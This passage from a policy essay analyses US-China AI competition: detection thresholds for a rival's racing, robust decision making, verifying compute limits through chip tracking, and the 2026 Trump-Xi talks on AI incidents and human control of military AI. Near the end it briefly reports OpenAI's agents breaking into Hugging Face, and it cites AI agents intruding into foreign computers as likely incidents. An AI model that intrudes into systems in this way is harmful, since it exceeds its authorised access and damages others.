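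Requiring two independent signs of cheating helps a little. Suppose each sign has an 80 per cent chance of appearing when the rival cheats and a 20 per cent chance when it doesn't. Waiting for both cuts the false alarm rate to 4 per cent, but it also cuts the detection rate to 64 per cent. The threshold falls only from 33 to 29 per cent.

### Testing a policy against many assumptions

Robust decision making is a method for cases where officials don't know what the outcomes are worth. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a book that RAND published in 2003. Instead of deciding what will probably happen and choosing the best policy for it, an analyst goes through these steps:

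1. List the possible policies, the results that matter and the facts that nobody knows.
2. Use a computer model to see how each policy does under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, without deciding how likely each combination is.
3. Find out what the failures have in common.
4. Change the policy to deal with those failures and test it again.

Lempert and his RAND colleague David Groves applied the method to a southern California water agency's plans. The agency's plan failed mainly when the climate became drier, imported water fell more than expected and less rain soaked into the ground. Lempert and Groves found that the plan did better if the agency monitored its supplies and invested more when they ran low. The agency could then respond to what happened instead of having to forecast the climate.

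A very small AI example illustrates the steps. The third policy is to hold back until the government catches the rival racing, and then race. The figures are average payoffs.

| Assumptions | Race | Always hold back | Hold back until the rival is caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance game, q = 0.8, d = 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 3.36 |
| Assurance game, q = 0.2, d = 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.44 |
| Assurance game, q = 0.2, d = 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
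| Prisoner's dilemma, q = 0.8, d = 0.8 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 3.36 |
| Both racing pays −3, racing alone pays 3, q = 0.2, d = 0.8 | −1.8 | 0.8 | −1.12 |

A common measure is regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best one in the same row. Racing has its highest regret, 2.6, in the last row. Waiting to catch the rival cheating before racing also does badly there, with a regret of 1.92, because the government then joins a race that is a disaster for both sides.

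An analyst who saw this would change the response. After catching the rival, the government could race only if tests suggested that both countries could survive the race, and otherwise pressure the rival in other ways, such as cutting off its chips. Even if that pressure achieved nothing, the policy would get 0.8 in the last row, and its worst regret would fall to 0.84, compared with 1 for always holding back. The revised policy depends on a judgement about how dangerous the technology is, which scientists can at least investigate.

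But whoever chooses the assumptions strongly influences the answer. If holding back alone in the second row meant a loss of 20, because the rival would enslave the loser, the revised policy would have a regret of 3.16, so racing would have the smallest worst-case regret of any option. JD Vance would presumably want that case in the table, and Arbel and Tokson would not. The method can't settle their disagreement, but it does identify the assumption behind it.

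### What inspectors can and can't see

Commitments with triggers work well only if the trigger can be detected reliably. Most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on chips, because large training runs need many of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight such proposals and found that verifiers would have to monitor the chips they know about, track new ones as factories make them, and find any that a country has hidden.

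Monitoring known chips is the most advanced of these jobs. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in declared data centres and installing cameras to make sure nobody moves the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates on-site inspection as ready for use, but describes it as labour-intensive and unable to monitor continuously.

Finding out what the chips are doing is harder. Inspectors could repeat part of a declared training run and compare the results, but they would need a data centre that both countries trusted. They could also limit the connections between chips. For example, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group, which would be enough to answer users' questions but not to take part in a large training run. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually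 Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording all traffic between a cluster and the outside. If these methods fail, inspectors can have the chips switched off.

Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect this to change in the next few years, although China is spending heavily to change it.

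Hidden chips are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to their owners. They think a more thorough search would still leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. Satellites can usually find a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, because it needs about 10 megawatts and its cooling towers look odd beside such a small building. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

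The figure of 10,000 comes from one openly published study, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But these results depend on nobody hiding the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a state could hide somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though the upper end would be difficult.

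How much this matters depends on what the agreement forbids. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is realistic, 10,000 of them could match Epoch AI's estimate of the computing used to train GPT-5 in about six months. Four of the eight proposals would ban training above a set limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would pass the lowest limit in three days but would need about eight years to reach the highest. A site with 100,000 would reach the highest in less than ten months. So verification can probably protect a high limit for now, but not a low one. Better algorithms will worsen the problem by reducing the computing a country needs to build a dangerous model.

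Inspectors would find research on those algorithms even harder to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that researchers had developed about half the innovations in two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher calls that amount of computing "effectively undetectable". Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret laboratory would eventually need more chips to test its best ideas. But if AI systems take over the research, a state could copy them to another building much more easily than it could recruit scientists. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt work on superintelligence, so he has little reason to exaggerate how hard a halt would be to verify.

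He would counter secret projects mostly by getting information from people. He thinks only tens of thousands of researchers may be able to advance the frontier, so inspectors could interview many of them, and governments could offer whistleblowers rewards and asylum. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but no member has ever used this right, perhaps because a false accusation would be embarrassing.

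Baker and colleagues, most of whom were at RAND, describe six largely independent kinds of check. Three use chips or devices attached to them, and a determined state could probably evade these until engineers make substantial progress. The other three, which are available now, are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence gathering. If each of these three had a 40 per cent chance of catching a secret project, together they would catch it 78 per cent of the time, close to the 80 per cent in the earlier example. But their chances are not fully independent, because a small, loyal team that can keep a secret from inspectors can probably keep it from spies too, as Soviet biological weapons scientists did for years.

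Even a working verification system takes time to set up, and a country can use that time to cheat. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) considers having countries declare data centres with more than 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. Staging the declarations would give verifiers time to build up their search, but it would also give states more opportunity to hide chips. The draft makes a useful comparison with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, where they were hard to detect.

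Inspections can also expose secrets. An inspector who sees training code may learn how to improve models at home, and a government planning sabotage could use a register of data centres as a target list. Baker and colleagues want devices that confirm compliance without showing the inspector the code or the model, but many of these don't exist yet. Methods that only count chips or limit their connections are safer but provide weaker evidence of compliance. American leaders don't seem ready for either approach. In September, Trump said of American AI that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

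### Talking to Beijing

Trump and Xi did agree that month, at a summit in Washington, to talk about AI. The White House recorded the agreement in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). As quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a separate channel for reporting incidents. In a one-page statement that CBS News calls light on details, China's Foreign Ministry also recorded a mechanism for AI incidents and a dialogue in November. The ministry added that the two countries' militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

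Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) says these were the first talks on AI between the two governments since Trump returned to office. The leaders described them differently. Hindustan Times' *Xi Jinping says US, China have ‘responsibility to ensure AI development’* reports that Xi spoke of a duty to keep AI under human control, while Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too.

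InfoCom points out that when the White House announced the channel, it did not give a starting date or say which incidents would count and what each side would share. Paul Triolo told the American broadcaster VOA that both countries would first need laws requiring companies to report serious incidents at home, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country would be a likely case. Kyle Chan of Brookings gives the example of an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital.

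An incident channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misreading, though it wouldn't reveal whether China is racing. Suppose Washington thinks an attack on an American hospital is equally likely to have been deliberate or accidental. If Beijing would promptly report 90 per cent of accidents and falsely report 30 per cent of deliberate attacks as accidents, a prompt report of an accident lowers the chance that the attack was deliberate from 50 to 25 per cent. A report that arrived with technical logs, before the Americans had found the source, would be harder to fake and should count for more.

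A communication channel between rivals also helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. That refusal is a reason for engineers to run the channel and use it for small incidents, so that it is already in use when a large one happens.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

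China's published account is more general. In Xinhua's report, carried in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi asked both countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the military agreement. When Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, both governments included the agreement in their written summaries. The new agreement would cover far more weapons, but Bessent is so far the only source for its details.

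His two phrases also mean different things. If humans must take part in any military decision, a drone that steers itself over the last stretch of its flight may break the agreement, and so may a ship's gun in automatic mode. If the rule covers only major actions, both may be allowed. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide what counts as major, and that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very hard, since satellite images can't show whether an officer approved a launch, and an army could change the software in wartime.

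Bessent didn't think the agreement changed the competition. Frudd quotes him as saying, "We must stay ahead." He also claimed that any AI attack comes from Chinese models, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier. An official who believes that claim would probably blame China for the next accident, which is the mistake the incident channel is meant to prevent.

The selfish reason for caution that Scharre described may be enough to make both armies keep the promise without inspections in peacetime, but it may not be enough in a war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations.
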